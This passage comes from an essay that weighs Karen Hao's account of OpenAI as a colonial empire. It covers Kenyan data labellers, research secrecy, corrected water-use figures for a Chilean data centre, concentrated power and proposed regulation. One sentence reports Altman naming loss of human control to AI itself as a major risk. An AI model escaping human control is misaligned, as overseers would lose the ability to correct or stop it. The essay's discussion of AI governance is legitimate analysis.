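Hao's most detailed case about labour is that of Mophat Okinyi, who worked in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama. OpenAI needed a filter to stop its models from producing violent and sexual material, and the filter had to learn from examples that people had labelled. In 2021 Sama's workers classified such texts, many of which OpenAI's researchers had deliberately prompted its models to write. Okinyi's team handled sexual content, including descriptions of child abuse. He had to review 15,000 pieces a month for less than $13 a day. If he worked 22 days a month, that was nearly 700 pieces a day at under two cents each.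 He became depressed, and his wife left him. Hao also profiles a refugee in Colombia who labelled data for pennies through an online platform.

Hao's evidence about knowledge concerns secrecy and research priorities. OpenAI published less and stopped submitting its work to peer review. It also persuaded much of the industry to follow its "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Labs that employ many of the best researchers can steer them towards questions that suit this approach. Hao also discusses the dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. The researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after managers objected to the paper.

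The civilising mission is the promise that AGI will benefit everyone. Altman wrote in 2024 that fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. According to Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, Hao asks, "a better future for whom?" She argues that such promises let OpenAI treat its own growth as a good deed and the harm to others as acceptable.

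### How far the comparison holds

AI companies differ most obviously from colonial empires in their use of force. Colonial empires conquered territory and ruled people who could not refuse, and Hao herself accepts that AI companies do not use such open violence. Uruguayans did refuse, and after Pena's victory and mass protests, Google switched to a cooling system that used no water and cut the planned data centre to a third of its size. Governments can also still punish a frontier lab, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

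Consent can be weak even without force. A worker in Nairobi with few other offers may sign a contract that nobody with better options would accept. Writers had even less choice, because labs copied their work without asking. That copying is the best support for Hao's claim about resources, although a writer whose book is copied still has the book, unlike an owner whose land is taken by a colonist.

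Many of these harms are also common in other large industries. Sama's workers had moderated content for Facebook before they worked for OpenAI, and Deck, who admires the book, says OpenAI is not the first technology company to resemble a colonial power. The water used in Iowa would have irrigated about 14 acres of corn, according to Masley (2025) in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, and the average corn farm there covers 346 acres. If AI companies behave like other big companies, ordinary labour and environmental law may deal with the problem better than a theory of empire, though the fact that Facebook's moderators had similar jobs does not make Okinyi's treatment more acceptable.

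Users clearly benefit from ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people choose to use it every week. Okinyi's work helped make it fit for use. But he and the users are different people, so their benefit does not settle whether he got a fair deal. Treating him better would also have cost little. Paying 1,000 workers an extra $50 a day for a year of 250 working days would cost $12.5 million, which is about what OpenAI took in every four and a half hours in March 2026.

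Hao's claim about knowledge is only partly right. Labs control what they publish about their models, but outsiders can study many models with downloadable weights, and her book shows that a determined journalist can find out a great deal. Her claim about the mission is better supported, because OpenAI defends its need for capital and its place at the frontier by appealing to humanity's interests.

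### The water figures

Some of Hao's figures were wrong. She wrote that a Google data centre proposed for Cerrillos, a municipality near Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the roughly 88,000 people who live there. Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged this in November 2025.

Hao took the residents' water consumption from a document that the local water agency supplied after a freedom of information request. The agency labelled its figures as litres, but they were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. Masley noticed that the printed number implied that each resident used only about 0.2 litres a day, far less than a person needs to drink. Hao replied that the number had seemed strange to her too. A colleague had asked the agency whether it had confused its units but got no answer, and Hao used the figure after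 Chilean journalists and organisations backed it.

Google had told the government that the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. The table divides this maximum, and Masley's lower estimate of normal use, by different measures of local consumption.

| Comparison | Calculation in litres a year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hao's original: maximum use against residents' use | 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 | About 1,045 times |
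| Hao's correction: the same, with the right units | 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 | 1.045 times |
| Masley's normal use against residents' use | 1,387,000,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 | About 27% |
| Masley's normal use against the whole local water system | 1,387,000,000 ÷ 54,148,639,000 | About 2.6% |

Masley thinks the maximum is misleading because companies ask for enough water to cover the hottest days with every machine running. A Google site in Oregon with a similar limit used only about a fifth of it. He therefore assumed 3.8 million litres a day for Cerrillos, or 1.387 billion a year. He made an arithmetic error of his own, giving the yearly total as 1.767 billion and the share of the water system as 3%.

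Hao (2025) published her correction on 17 December and took full responsibility. The sentence now says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She kept Google's maximum because experts disagree on how much to subtract from it, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked a Spanish region to let three existing data centres use 48% more. Her wording accurately describes what Google might have used, but the figure is a maximum.

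Hao also corrected her worldwide estimate that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave this as the amount withdrawn, which includes water that power stations take from a river for cooling and then return. About a tenth of that amount would evaporate. In the new text, she changed "consume" to "use" and explained that much of the water goes to generating electricity.

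Masley praised Hao for the changes, though he still disagrees with parts of the chapter. He argues more broadly that data centres use little water by national standards. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he put their share of American freshwater consumption at about 0.2% in 2023, and most of them served the internet in general, not AI. A small national share can still be a serious burden for one town in a drought, and people in Cerrillos could reasonably object to a data centre that might use as much water as they do. But the corrected figure no longer supports the picture of a company draining a region, and water was an important part of Hao's comparison with colonial plunder. The error does not affect her evidence about data or about Okinyi.

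### The founders' own fear of concentrated power

OpenAI's founders themselves feared concentrated power, and Sutskever wrote of an "AGI dictatorship" in a 2017 email. On 14 September 2026, Altman also named concentrated power as one of two ways AI could go very badly, along with losing control to AI itself (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). In posts reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), he warned that a person or company could use an extraordinarily powerful AI to force its worldview on everyone else. One of his examples was "one lab ending up with too much power".

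Hao worries about the power that labs already have over workers, writers and towns, while Altman fears what somebody could do with a far more capable system. Hao would count his fear as part of the civilising mission. OpenAI presented itself as the lab that people could trust with a dangerous technology, and that claim helped to justify its growth. The founding emails support her argument, since Altman's opening case to Musk was that somebody other than Google should build AI first.

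Evidence of present harms is not evidence against future dangers, or vice versa, though some readers treat the two worries as rivals. Deck praises Hao for turning attention from a theoretical future to harms that have already happened. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years might answer that water in Cerrillos matters little by comparison. But a company can underpay data workers now and gain frightening power later, and it may gain that power more easily if nobody stopped it from underpaying them.

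The two criticisms conflict more over competition. The founders responded to one powerful lab by starting another. Having more labs makes it less likely that any single company will control AGI, but it also intensifies the race that led Anthropic and others to weaken their safety promises. More labs also need more data centres and data workers, which worsens the problem Hao criticises.

Altman's April principles left out a range of competing providers, but OpenAI wrote in its November essay that it wanted many companies to succeed and no sole winner. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* goes further and rejects control of the economy even by an "oligopoly", a small group of dominant companies. That standard is demanding for a company worth $1.25 trillion in an industry with only a handful of frontier labs.

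### The remedies they imply

| Criticism | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Altman cannot be trusted | A new chief executive | The successor would face the same competitors |
| OpenAI's institutions are weak | Disclosure laws and independent auditors | Somebody must have the power to act on what auditors find |
| Competition rewards haste | The same binding rules for every frontier lab | Labs in other countries might not follow them |
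| One lab could control AGI | Several labs, wide access and limits on superintelligence | More labs may mean a faster race |
| Labs exploit workers and resources | Fair wages, smaller models and more openness | Companies profit from building larger models |

Hao wants developers to build smaller models for particular tasks. Science News describes her favourite example, an Indigenous-led project in New Zealand that uses AI to help revive the Māori language. The project shows that useful AI does not require an enormous company, but it cannot replace a general assistant that writes software and answers medical questions. Her proposals on wages are easier to adopt, because a lab could pay data workers more without changing its models.

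Independent scrutiny has the widest support. Toner wants auditors with legal access, Hao wants rules that force developers to be more transparent, and Altman wrote in September that OpenAI was excited by the idea of independent auditors. They would probably disagree about what the auditors should examine, since an audit designed to prevent catastrophes might not cover the pay of contractors in Nairobi.

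OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should set limits on the most powerful models. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's November proposal relies on agreement between labs, whereas Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block training or release. If competition makes labs break their promises, Amodei's approach is more likely to work, because a lab can leave a voluntary agreement when staying in it becomes a disadvantage. Altman has also said that change should come through the democratic process. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* called this a good instinct but objected that OpenAI had fought legislators who tried to regulate AI.

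These proposals leave open whether private companies should own such a technology at all. Thompson asked Clark about this, noting that the United States does not let companies build nuclear weapons for profit. Clark compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons all at once, and said that companies should work with governments to remove the dangerous products. He gives a reasonable account of how to restrict what the factory makes but does not explain why a company should own it.
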